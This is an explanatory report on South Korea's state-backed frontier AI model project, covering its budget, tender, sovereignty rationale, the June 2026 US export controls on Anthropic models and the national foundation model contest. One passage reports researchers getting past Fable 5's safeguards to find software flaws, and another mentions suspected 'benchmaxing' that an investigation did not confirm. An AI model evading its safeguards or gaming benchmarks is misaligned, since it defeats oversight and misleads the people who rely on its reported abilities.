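# South Korea's 4.7 trillion won state-backed frontier AI model project

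## The project, its money and its timetable

The frontier project is a South Korean government programme to build an AI model that can compete near the top of the international field. The Ministry of Science and ICT runs it and intends to invest about 4.7 trillion won (US$3.5 billion) in exchange for shares. It expects private investors to add a corresponding sum. A tender will decide who builds the model, and work should begin in March 2027. South Korea's National Assembly passed the budget that includes the ministry's funding on 2 December 2026.

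Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung presented the plan to reporters in Seoul on Friday 2 October 2026. The project aims to build a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open-source models, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). Ryu said at the briefing that matching the richest American companies was not a realistic goal. The project will run alongside the national foundation model contest, in which the ministry has been eliminating teams in stages since 2025.

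A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data so that its developers or others can adapt it to many tasks, from answering questions to writing software. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at a given time, so a model can lose that status without getting worse if rivals release better ones.

A token is a word or a piece of a word, and developers measure their training text in tokens. They train and run most large models on chips called GPUs (graphics processing units). In training, thousands of GPUs process the tokens together and adjust the model's internal numbers as they go. Such a project therefore has to obtain two things in bulk, chips and text, which take up nearly all of the budget.

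### From the budget request to the vote

The funding became public a month before the plan. On 1 September 2026 the cabinet approved the science ministry's 2027 budget request, which totalled 29.6476 trillion won. The request included funds for 10,000 GPUs, training data and talent, according to *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026), published on the news site iNews24. The stated purpose was to build a model that could compete with the global frontier, but no separate total was given for a project. The ministry was still considering how to link the new work to the existing contest.

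The figure of 4.7 trillion won followed on 8 September, when government officials gave it to the Yonhap news agency. The Korea Herald carried the Yonhap story as *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026). The officials mentioned an independent fund and included the sum in the ministry's AI budget, but one said the exact details were not yet settled. The same evening, 이데일리's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026) reported that the money would come from the Future Response Fund, a new state fund the government was creating alongside the 2027 budget.

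Ryu's briefing on 2 October set out a programme and dates for the money, but the programme was not very clear. When reporters repeatedly asked how the new project related to the contest, Ryu answered that most points were under discussion. That night the ministry issued a further explanation, quoted in 이 (2026), *독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진*. The ministry said the frontier project is a separate new undertaking that neither stops nor replaces the contest, and conceded that its attempt to explain the links between the two had caused confusion.

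At parliament's annual audit of the science ministry on 6 October, Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, said he had proposed the project himself and discussed it with the presidential office and the finance authorities. Park Jeong-ha, a lawmaker from the opposition People Power Party, asked to see records of who had decided what. Bae replied that the project was at the ideas stage and that some minutes did not yet exist, according to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*.

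Park raised the subject again on 23 October and asked for the draft budget that the ministry had reportedly sent to the finance authorities on 29 May. Bae said that those authorities opposed its release but that the lawmaker's office could inspect it. *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정* (서, 2026) records the exchange, which suggests that the ministry prepared its spending request well before it worked out the design. If the May date is right, it asked for the money about four months before Ryu described the project in public, and it still had not settled the project's legal form in late October.

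The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. Of the 251 members present, 181 voted for it, 34 voted against and 36 abstained. The budget is 825.026 trillion won, the largest in the country's history and about 4.1 trillion more than the government had requested. The main dispute had been over the Future Response Fund, which the parties agreed to create after cutting its planned spending from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion (박, 2026, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*).

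The science ministry came out of the negotiations with a final budget of 29.729 trillion won, 81.5 billion won above the request. Another 8.3 trillion won from the new fund will go to growth industries and to training scientists and AI specialists. These figures come from 박 (2026), *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*, a ZDNet Korea report on the ministry's announcement.

### The tender and the start date

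Under Ryu's timetable, the ministry would publish the tender as soon as parliament approves the budget, choose the recipient of the investment as early as February 2027, and start development soon after. Choi Dong-won, the official in charge of AI infrastructure policy, said the tender has to wait because budget procedure does not allow the ministry to announce a programme's details before its funding is final. 이 (2026) reports both statements in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, puts the start of development in March, as does 凤凰网's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report.

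The tender notice does not seem to have appeared by 3 December, but that was only one day after the vote, so this is hardly a delay. Press accounts of the ministry's final budget, which came out on 3 December, list the start of work on a top-level model among the things the money will pay for and do not mention a call for applications.

Two dates in the English-language coverage are wrong or at least doubtful. Nam wrote that the ministry would outline the application criteria before the end of October. But on 23 October Bae told parliament that there was still no firm plan for how the state would invest, and Choi's remark about budget procedure also points to December. Nam also dated the choice of two finalists in the older contest to the end of 2026, but the ministry's statement puts it in February 2027.

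The second date matters because the ministry wants to use the contest's results when it chooses a developer for the frontier project. The contest's third stage runs to the end of January, and Ryu expected the final evaluation to finish around the middle of February. The state-owned Korea Development Bank must also carry out a financial review, because the state is buying shares. Ryu said this review would take considerable time, 안 (2026) reported in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*. A February selection would therefore have to come in the second half of the month, with the bank's review finished or nearly finished. This schedule allows a start in March but leaves almost no room for delay.

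### What the 4.7 trillion won is for

The budget request of 1 September contains three lines that match the project's description.

| Purpose | Amount (won) | Share of the three |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 GPUs of the "Vera Rubin" class | 3.85 trillion | 82.4% |
| High-quality data, about one trillion tokens | 800 billion | 17.1% |
| A programme for generative-AI talent | 25 billion | 0.5% |
| Sum | 4.675 trillion | 100% |

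Vera Rubin is a generation of chips from the American company Nvidia. The word "class" means the ministry can obtain an equivalent instead. The first line averages 385 million won per GPU, or roughly $285,000 at the early October exchange rate, and the second averages 0.8 won per token.

We can safely infer that these lines make up the frontier project's 4.7 trillion won. Nam, describing what the equity investment should cover, lists 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won for training data, which match the first two lines of the request, with the first rounded. It is less clear whether the investment includes the 25 billion won for talent, because the GPU and data lines alone total 4.65 trillion won and the sum rounds to 4.7 trillion with or without the talent money. The difference is negligible for the project's budget. The ministry has assigned 154 times as much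 public money to chips as to talent.

The ministry's whole AI budget request for 2027 was 9.4211 trillion won, which is 57 per cent of what the entire government planned to spend on AI. 서 gives its four parts:

- 5.5937 trillion won for top-level AI models and technology
- 1.8611 trillion for AI services and their use
- 1.1707 trillion for what the ministry calls an inclusive AI society, which includes university programmes and an international AI hub
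- 795.6 billion for three "megaprojects" in data centres, robotics and other physical AI, and AI chips

The frontier project's three budget lines all fall under the first heading. They make up about 84 per cent of that heading and almost exactly half of the ministry's AI budget. The project would cost nearly nineteen times the 250 billion won that the ministry set aside for a free chatbot and AI agents for the general public, a service it expects to handle ten million users a day.

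The project also accounts for all of the growth in the ministry's AI budget announced in September. The 2027 request was 84.3 per cent higher than the 2026 budget, which must therefore have been about 5.1 trillion won. Without the project's three lines, the request would be about 4.75 trillion won, less than the 2026 budget. The comparison is rough, because some of the 2026 money will also have gone to GPUs.

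### Whether parliament cut the sum

The state's contribution is given as 4.6 trillion won, 4.7 trillion or "about 5 trillion", depending on the speaker and the date. Ryu used the last figure when speaking to reporters on 2 October, rounding the budgeted 4.7 trillion that the ministry gave in the same briefing. The rounded figure has had some effect on the coverage. At the October audit, Park described a 16 trillion won project, with 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from private investors. Park's figure for the state share is Ryu's rounded one, and the budget does not include the 11 trillion.

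The 4.6 trillion won figure is harder to explain because the ministry used it after the vote. Both 박's account of the final budget and 연 (2026), in *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조원...AI･첨단과학기술 본격 투자*, give 4.6 trillion won for GPUs, data infrastructure, talent and related items. Parliament had just cut 6.4 trillion won from the fund that is to supply the equity, so a cut to this project would not be surprising.

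But Park was already using the figure of 4.6 trillion won at a hearing on 6 October, eight weeks before the vote, when parliament had not yet changed anything. 서's report of that hearing has the figure in its headline. The exact sum is 4.675 trillion won, which is 4.7 trillion when rounded to the nearest tenth and 4.6 trillion when the remaining digits are dropped. That would explain both figures without any cut.

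One difficulty with this explanation is that the ministry seems to round to the nearest unit elsewhere in the December accounts, not down. The 12.377 trillion won requested for advanced technology outside AI became 12.4 trillion in the final budget, and the 795.6 billion for the megaprojects became 800 billion. Rounded the same way, 4.675 trillion would be 4.7 trillion. The ministry may have treated this line differently, the 4.6 trillion may cover a slightly different set of items, or parliament may have trimmed the project a little.

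Settling the question requires a line-by-line table of the final budget. Dropped digits seem likelier than a cut, because the 4.6 trillion figure was used in October. If there was a cut, it was small. A sum that rounds to 4.6 trillion won lies between 4.55 and 4.65 trillion, so the cut would be 25 to 125 billion won, less than 3 per cent of the request.

### What is decided and what is not

Decided, by parliament or by the ministry's public commitment:

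- The 2027 budget includes about 4.6 or 4.7 trillion won for the chips, data and talent, and parliament has agreed to the new fund.
- The ministry will choose the developer through a new and open tender. The contest's two finalists do not qualify automatically, and companies from outside the contest may apply.
- The older contest continues to its planned end.

Not decided, on the latest public statements:

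- Whether the state will invest through a special purpose company, meaning a company set up for this project alone, or in some other way.
- How much private money counts as a "corresponding" sum, and whether foreign investors may supply any of it.
- What level of performance the model has to reach. Ryu said that the ministry was working on a concrete target with outside experts.
- Whether the contest's finalists will have an advantage in the tender.

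## Why South Korea wants a top model of its own

Sovereign AI is AI that a country can build, run and change without another country's permission. A country can have one of these abilities without the others. Running a model independently requires computers that nobody abroad can switch off. Changing one freely requires its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Building one requires the people, data and chips to train a new model from scratch.

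The national foundation model contest already uses a standard of this kind. Teams must be able to design the model, prepare its data and carry out the main round of training themselves, according to 이 (2026), in *[이성엽의 IT프리즘] 국가대표 AI, 모두의 AI 그리고 프런티어 AI의 구분*, a column by a professor of technology law at Korea University. The professor's reason is that if every Korean service ran on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the country would rely on foreigners for both core technology and data.

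### Four ways to get a strong model

Most users of AI buy access under contract and send requests over the internet to a model on the supplier's computers. A foreign supplier can also host its model in a Korean data centre, or a Korean company can download an open-weight model and adapt it. Training a new model is the fourth option and by far the most expensive.

| Option | Can Korea run it without permission? | Can Korea change it? | Can Korea build the next one? |
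|---|---|---|---|
| Buy access under contract | No | Only as far as the supplier allows | No |
| Host a foreign company's model in Korea | Only while the supplier agrees | Only as far as the supplier allows | No |
| Adapt an open-weight model | Yes, once downloaded | Yes | Not by this means alone |
| Train a model of its own | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it can get the chips |

Korean customers still depend on a foreign supplier when its model is hosted in Korea. Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, said when it opened its Seoul office in June 2026 that it was considering domestic infrastructure and data residency for Korean customers, according to DigitalToday's *Anthropic Seoul office faces early test as export controls seen easing*. Data residency, which keeps a customer's data in the country, helps a bank or ministry meet Korean data rules, but the supplier keeps the weights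 and can still withdraw the model.

### The government's argument

The science ministry has not published its reasoning as a formal argument. Vice Minister Ryu gave most of it at the briefing on 2 October, and it comes to this:

1. The most capable models are now strategic assets.
2. A foreign government can restrict access to them.
3. Weaker Korean models cannot fill the gap.
4. The state should therefore pay for a strong one.

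In the exchange that 안 transcribed, Ryu described the planned model as a national security and strategic asset. The ministry also wrote that the project addresses national security needs, along with "other major challenges facing humanity". As reported, neither named a particular military or intelligence use.

Ryu said that the government and Korean companies agreed that global competition had entered a completely different phase since the preview of Claude Mythos in April 2026, Nam reported. Mythos can find and exploit weaknesses in software at an expert level, and its preview set off what Kim (2026), in *Anthropic Faces New Restrictions*, calls a global "Mythos Shock". Anthropic gave access only to vetted institutions, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers did.

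The preview therefore raised concerns among governments without such a model about what the model could do and who could use it. South Korea did not secure its place in Glasswing until June.

On the third point, Ryu said the ministry had to choose between a mid-tier model and one that could compete with the world's best. It asked companies and experts whether more GPUs for each contestant would close the gap, and they said no. Ryu said support on the scale of 1,000 GPUs per company cannot keep up with frontier models. The answer is plausible, but some of those companies had a stake in it because they can apply for the 4.7 trillion won.

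The project aims only to match the top Chinese models, so if Washington cut off access to the best American ones, the Korean replacement would still be weaker. The argument for having a replacement therefore holds only if a model at the Chinese level is good enough for the tasks that matter. Ryu said such a model could solve a great many problems, but the ministry has yet to say which ones.

The case for public funding also assumes that private companies would not build the model by themselves, though officials mostly left this unstated. If a domestic model protects the whole country from a cut-off, its developer earns only the sales revenue and not the value of that protection, so it will tend to invest too little. This justifies some public money, but it doesn't show whether 4.7 trillion won is the right amount.

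### The order of June 2026

Two months after the preview, American export controls tested the second premise. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June the American government imposed export controls on both and told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. This chronology comes from Anthropic's own *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

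Anyone in South Korea who had started using Fable 5 lost access to it after three days. The order also affected the Korean members of Glasswing. On 3 June the science ministry had announced that the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), a state body, had secured access to Mythos. Stockopedia's *South Korea secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says* lists Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom among the companies also reported to be joining.

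It is less certain how much these organisations lost. *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) says they had received access and the order blocked it, but DigitalToday wrote that the order halted the process of granting access. Either way, they could have used Mythos for little more than a week at most, and no Korean organisation seems to have reported a specific loss. The order did not cover Anthropic's older models.

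Access returned more slowly for foreigners than for Americans. The US government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners when the controls ended. 한 (2026), in *美정부, 앤트로픽 첨단 AI '미토스5' 수출통제 해제*, expected users in Korea to regain both models. But on 1 July the Korean government and the participating companies told 안 that they had confirmed nothing beyond Anthropic's announcement. This difference in treatment supports the ministry's premise better than the 18-day suspension does, because the suspension applied to everyone.

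SK Telecom, one of the three teams left in the national foundation model contest, is a more awkward case for Seoul. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* summarises WIRED reporting that the White House had the company's access to Mythos revoked over alleged ties to China, days before the general order. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* reports that SK Telecom denied any such ties. If WIRED's report is right, Washington can cut off a single company from an allied country over a suspicion that the company disputes.

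Accounts differ on what caused the order, and the cause affects how likely a repeat is. Anthropic traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic about possible use by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports that two anonymous White House officials told the Washington Post the administration had been considering controls for weeks. Anthropic says it has repaired the safeguard, but if the order came from distrust of foreign users, that distrust would last longer.

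Later events suggest that the risk will last. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first. In early August the administration reportedly completed a framework for the release of frontier models but kept it secret. The framework is voluntary in name only, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Two months later the text was still unpublished, so Korean officials could not plan around its rules. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, lists among the unknowns whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

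Because the order applied by nationality, Korean staff would have lost access to Mythos whether it ran in a Seoul data centre or in Virginia. Only a model whose weights were under Korean control would have remained available to them.

Korean experts drew different lessons at the time. Kim Seungjoo, a professor of cybersecurity at Korea University, called for urgent research on using sovereign AI for national security. Choi Byungho, another professor there, expected Washington to use AI models as bargaining chips, but still wanted Korea to make the most of American models while it improved its own for cyber defence. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum* reports both views. The security industry warned against relying on foreign software alone and proposed its own "AI shield", according to 윤 (2026), in *미국산 AI 차단에 날벼락"…韓 보안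 진영, 독자 'AI 방패' 만든다[미토스 수출통제②]*.

The order was a good argument for the frontier project, but it may not have prompted it. The ministry's draft budget reportedly dates from 29 May, two weeks before the order. If that draft already included the project, the April preview is the more likely trigger.

### Chinese models are free to download

The first objection to the plan is that Korea could adapt a leading Chinese open-weight model now, at a small fraction of the cost. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Nobody in Washington or Beijing could then switch off a copy running on Korean machines. The project aims to roughly match the best Chinese open models, so the state would be paying trillions of won for capabilities that are already available for free.

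Anthropic's tests after the June order give this objection some support. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report and could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Every other model that Anthropic tried on the demonstration, including its own small ones, could produce it too. But Anthropic wanted to show that the incident was minor, and it described the tasks as routine defensive work. It still ranks Mythos 5 above every other model at finding and exploiting flaws. The tests therefore show that an open model can do ordinary security work, but not that one could replace Mythos.

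Supporters of a Korean model can reply that foreign developers may stop releasing models for download. A downloaded model keeps working but becomes outdated, and its developer decides whether to publish the next one. Lee Jinwon, chief technology officer of the Korean chip company HyperAccel, said in June that some Chinese models were already closed to foreign users. Officials may also be reluctant to use a model trained in China in defence networks, because they could not fully inspect what it had learned.

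I find neither reply decisive — 

the state could store copies of the best open models as cheap insurance and replace them for as long as new ones appear. What a download cannot supply is the ability to train a successor, and the case for the project rests mainly on how much that ability is worth.

A narrower model is another option. The shock in April was about hacking, and the government is already developing a separate foundation model for cybersecurity, to analyse malicious code, detect weaknesses and respond to attacks. 이 considers this model justified on national security grounds, but asks how much of it should be built on a general Korean model. If it needs a strong general model as its base, the security argument also supports the frontier project. Otherwise, the cybersecurity model alone could address part of the project's stated motive at lower cost.

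### The chips are still American

More than four fifths of the project's public money is for Nvidia GPUs or their equivalent. By the strict definition, a model trained on them is not fully sovereign. Korea could run and change it without permission, but building it would still require chips that an American company designs and the US government can control.

Dependence on chips differs from dependence on access to a model, because a supplier can end access within hours, as Anthropic did, while chips keep working after delivery. An embargo would stop Korea from expanding or replacing its machines, but the finished model would stay in service. Korea is exposed mostly before the chips are delivered and again when they grow old, and it has not yet chosen the company that will use them.

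Korea also has bargaining power, because Samsung and SK Hynix are major producers of the memory that AI chips need. Lim Jong-in, a cybersecurity professor at Korea University, argued in June that Korea should use its strength in chip manufacturing to become a trusted partner and keep its access to the best foreign models. Lim thought it would be extremely difficult to replace those models through the national foundation model contest, and saw the contest's value in nurturing the domestic industry. This argument supports an alternative to building a top model as much as it defends building one, because the leverage that secures chips might also secure access to foreign models.

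Yet the June order also shut out Samsung and SK Hynix. Their position in the chip trade did not win them an exemption within 18 days. Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential secretary for AI policy, favoured continuing to cooperate abroad while building up Korea's own capabilities.

### Who would use it

A model that few people use has little strategic value. Companies could not move their work to it overnight if they lost access to foreign models, and its developer would have little income to pay for the next version. Large Korean companies are already buying from foreign developers. Anthropic presented Naver, Hanwha Solutions and Nexon as major customers when it opened its Seoul office, five days after the export controls began. Shin, in *Anthropic*, also lists LG CNS among the companies that were expanding their use of Claude. Naver develops its own models, and LG CNS belongs to the same group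 as LG AI Research, one of the three teams remaining in the contest.

In this project, the state is buying shares and hopes to pass the returns on to the public. That fits badly with the argument that a security asset doesn't need commercial success and that the armed forces and ministries would be enough users, though the same argument would be a reasonable defence of a grant.

Government rules have created some demand for Korean models. Companies that run the government's planned free AI service for the public must use Korean models that meet the contest's standard of independence for at least half of the service. A company with its own model must also use other Korean companies' models for at least 30 per cent. According to 이, the country has about 23 million users of generative AI, while roughly one person in three does not use AI at all, so the service could bring domestic models a large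 audience. But 이 warns that a free general-purpose service, if it expands too far, could compete with the private Korean companies the policy is meant to help.

The same concern came up the day after the budget vote. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, said the government must become the first customer of Korean AI companies. Ko wanted it to build as few public chatbots as possible and buy commercial Korean services instead, so that start-ups gain the delivery record they need to win other customers. Kim Dong-hwan, head of the AI company 42Maru, asked the state to create early demand and to judge the budget by how many companies grow and how much economic value they produce, not by the amount spent. Both spoke to 김 (2026) for *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*.

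Public purchasing may be moving toward foreign suppliers. In September the National Intelligence Service was consulting on looser security rules that would make it much easier for foreign cloud companies to serve the public sector. 최 (2026), in *[단독]국정원, 클라우드 보안 개정…해외 CSP 공공 진입 문턱 낮춘다*, attributes the change to a digital trade dispute with the United States and other countries, and to growing demand for cloud services as agencies adopt AI. Amazon and Google already sell access to Claude through their clouds. Under looser rules, a ministry could find it easier to buy the American model than to wait for the Korean one, and the trade dispute limits how openly the government can discourage that choice.

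## The elimination contest that came first

The science ministry launched the national foundation model contest in June 2025, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The ministry gives several Korean teams chips and data, compares their models every few months and drops the weakest until two teams remain. The stated target is at least 95 per cent of the performance of the leading global models. Minister Bae later said that the state had too few GPUs to hand out when it planned the contest, 서 reported. This shortage helps to explain why the ministry chose elimination. Two public bodies, the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA) and the Telecommunications Technology Association, jointly oversee the work, according to The Investor.

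| Stage | Date of result | Who competed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 4 August 2025 | 15 applicants | Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research enter |
| First evaluation | 15 January 2026 | The five teams | Naver Cloud and NC AI leave |
| Extra selection | Between the two evaluations | New applicants | Motif Technologies enters |
| Second evaluation | 18 August 2026 | Four teams | Motif Technologies leaves |
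| Third evaluation | Mid-February 2027 (planned) | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage | One more team is to leave |

### Five teams from fifteen applicants

The ministry reviewed documents from fifteen applicants, heard presentations from ten and chose five, according to Inven Global's *Naver Cloud, UpStage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research*. Each winner led a consortium. The games company Krafton was a major partner in the one led by SK Telecom, a mobile carrier. NC AI's included three universities, the broadcaster MBC and industrial firms such as POSCO DX.

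Kakao, KT, Motif Technologies, Konan Technology and the science university KAIST were eliminated after reaching the presentation stage. The judges assessed each team's technical ability and experience, the quality of its goals, its development strategy and its expected impact. They also gave the winners credit for promising to let other companies use their models commercially. These details come from The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*.

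All five teams asked for data. The ministry planned to spend 10 billion won on data for everyone and 20 billion on broadcast video, and to give each team another 2.8 billion for its own data. The total is 44 billion won, compared with the 800 billion in the frontier project's budget. Only Upstage, a start-up, asked for help with talent, and the state agreed to pay the salaries and research costs of teams that Upstage recruited abroad.

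Upstage, NC AI and LG AI Research received GPUs in 2025. The allotment was either 512 Nvidia B200 chips or 1,024 of the older H100s. Two other contestants, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, got none that year because the ministry had picked them to lease GPUs to the project. They were to become eligible for chips in the second half of 2026.

### The first cut

The ministry had planned to remove one team every six months, but on 15 January 2026 it removed two. Benchmarks, which are standard tests for models, counted for 40 points, expert judgement for 35 and users' opinions for 25. LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points, and the five teams averaged 79.7, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026). The other four teams must therefore have averaged about 77. Vice Minister Ryu withheld their individual scores because publishing them might harm the companies.

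These scores make the models look somewhat better than they are. The evaluation included separate benchmarks agreed with individual teams, because each consortium was building something different. Ryu also said at the briefing that some teams, including LG's, had reached 100 per cent or more of the performance of their target models. But each company had set its own target, and Ryu conceded that a gap to the very best models remained. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026) reports the exchange.

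Only NC AI scored too low to stay in the contest. Naver Cloud scored high enough, but the ministry removed it for breaking a rule about where its model came from.

### What counts as "from scratch"

The ministry allows teams to use open-source designs and code, but not weights that someone else has trained. A team that starts from a published model must reset the weights to fresh starting values and train them again on data it has obtained itself. The contest counts a model that meets this requirement as built "from scratch".

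Naver's model handled video and sound as well as text. Such a model needs encoders, which turn images or audio into numbers that the language model can process. Naver had taken its encoders' weights from Qwen, a family of open models by the Chinese company Alibaba, and left them frozen, meaning that its own training didn't change them. Naver had disclosed the borrowing in its technical report.

Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part made up only a small share of the project. Ryu accepted that there was no licensing problem, but said the company had never asked beforehand whether it could use the encoders and that its explanation came too late to count. Accounts differ on whether the evaluation had only begun by then (The Asia Business Daily) or had already finished (Inven Global's translation of the briefing).

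The decision is hard to fault under the rule as Ryu stated it, because Naver had not trained the frozen weights. But the penalty took little account of how much of the model was borrowed. The borrowing also did not weaken Korea's ability to run or change the model, since Naver already had the weights. It cast doubt only on the ability to build the next model, and perhaps not even on that if Naver really had a working encoder of its own.

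The ministry seems to have recognized the problem. It insisted that its guidelines had contained examples, but promised more detailed ones for the second round. Points would then vary with how much of the training a team had done itself. Naver might have avoided elimination under such a graded scale.

Two of the teams that advanced had also faced criticism, and the industry was already arguing about the unauthorised use of Chinese open models. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026), Kim Kyung-man, the ministry's head of AI policy, said that evaluators had faulted Upstage for not properly crediting open-source models, and SK Telecom for something similar. Ryu answered that both teams had designed their models and trained the weights themselves, and that most experts saw the missing references as an ethical shortcoming, not a reason to fail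 a team.

According to Ryu, the ministry reached this conclusion by checking the teams' technical reports. This is limited proof, because the companies write those reports themselves. Naver was caught because of a sentence in its own report, and a team that copied weights without disclosing it would have been harder to catch this way.

### Filling the empty place

The ministry wanted four teams in the second round, so Ryu announced a new call for applicants the same day. Any company could apply, including the two that had just lost, and the first result would not count against them. The team chosen would get the same total development time and support as the others.

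Within three days Naver Cloud, Kakao and NC AI had all said they were not considering a second attempt. Many in the industry thought trying again offered little benefit for the risk, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). The place went to Motif Technologies, a small company that had lost in the original selection five months before Ryu's call.

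The extra selection came up again at parliament's audit in October. 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여* reported that five of its eight judges had taken part in judging earlier rounds, and that three of those five had sat on the panel for the evaluation that removed Naver Cloud and NC AI. This does not show bias, and experienced judges may well have been better. But a shortage of registered evaluators would not justify the overlap. NIPA has 7,521 of them, and 4,326 had evaluated nothing in the past five years, although probably few of those can judge a large language model. Park Yun-kyu, who heads the agency, promised to look at the repeated use of the same people.

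### The second cut

Three teams had submitted their models by mid-July 2026, and Motif, which had started later, had until the end of the month (서, 2026, *독파모 2차전 앞두고 막판 분주…'산업 활용성'에 총력*). The ministry kept the split of 40, 35 and 25 points but changed what went into it. It added a harder international benchmark and a panel drawn from the general public (정, 2026, *독파모 2차도 이변 없었다···LG·SKT·업스테이지 생존*).

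The new benchmark was the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models from around the world. The National Information Society Agency (NIA), another public body, ran a second set of tests covering mathematics, knowledge, long texts, safety, reliability, Korean and the following of instructions. Two days after the result, following questions about the criteria, the ministry published this breakdown, which 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, gives in full:

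| Part of the evaluation | Points available | Average of four teams | Highest score | Team with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 9.48 | 11.9 | Motif Technologies |
| NIA benchmark | 15 | 13.05 | 13.4 | SK Telecom |
| Outside experts | 35 | 28.75 | 29.5 | LG AI Research |
| Professional users | 15 | 10.53 | 11.6 | SK Telecom |
| General public | 10 | 7.03 | 7.6 | LG AI Research |

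The averages add up to about 69 points, eleven fewer than in January. The harder benchmark can explain the drop, so it does not show that the models got worse. Upstage advanced without placing first in any of the five parts, while Motif was eliminated despite having the best result on the international test.

Press accounts attributed this to the users' scores. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026) called the users' 25 points the deciding factor because the gap between first and fourth place was widest there, at 5.0 points, compared with 4.0 for the benchmarks and 2.4 for the experts. In the question session transcribed by 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*, Ryu denied that any one part had been decisive, but also said that Motif had done less well on usability.

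The arithmetic fits the press account reasonably well. Motif was about 3.2 points ahead of the average of its three rivals on the Artificial Analysis index. If users ranked it last, it would have been 5.0 points behind the leader in the user scores, which could have cancelled that advantage. This is a guess, because the ministry did not publish Motif's user scores.

Ryu said the votes of the 185 citizens made no difference to who was eliminated. The ministry had drawn the citizens at random from about 1,400 volunteers and then screened them for conflicts of interest. So if usability was the reason Motif was eliminated, the decision rested on the marks of the professional users, who were 49 heads of AI start-ups, and of the ten outside experts, who also assessed a model's wider effects.

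Some people also suspected "benchmaxing", which means tuning a model to a test's known questions or style so that its score overstates its ability. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. The firm reported finding no sign of systematic memorisation or overfitting, and the ministry did not factor the suspicion into the scores.

Motif filed an objection, pointing to its first place on the index. The weight of usability was already in dispute because the ministry had raised it from 10 to 15 points within the expert evaluation. Kim Kyung-man defended the change as true to the contest's purpose and said the companies had agreed to it before the ministry announced it. 서 (2026) reported on 27 August, in *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*, that Kim had promised a decision within fifteen days. Accounts from October still list only three teams, so the objection did not bring Motif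 back.

Whether the ministry kept the right teams depends on what it wanted. A company putting Korean AI into factories and public offices needs a model that people find easy to use, so giving users a quarter of the points makes sense for that goal. But the ministry dropped the team with the strongest evidence that it could get close to the world's best models. It might have done better to ask for the two things separately.

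### The models the teams built

SK Telecom's first-round entry, A.X K1, has 519 billion parameters, or individual weights. Its successor, A.X K2, has 688 billion, about a third more. 안 and 서 (2026) reported in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것* that the average result on fourteen Korean and international benchmarks rose by 32.2 percentage points.

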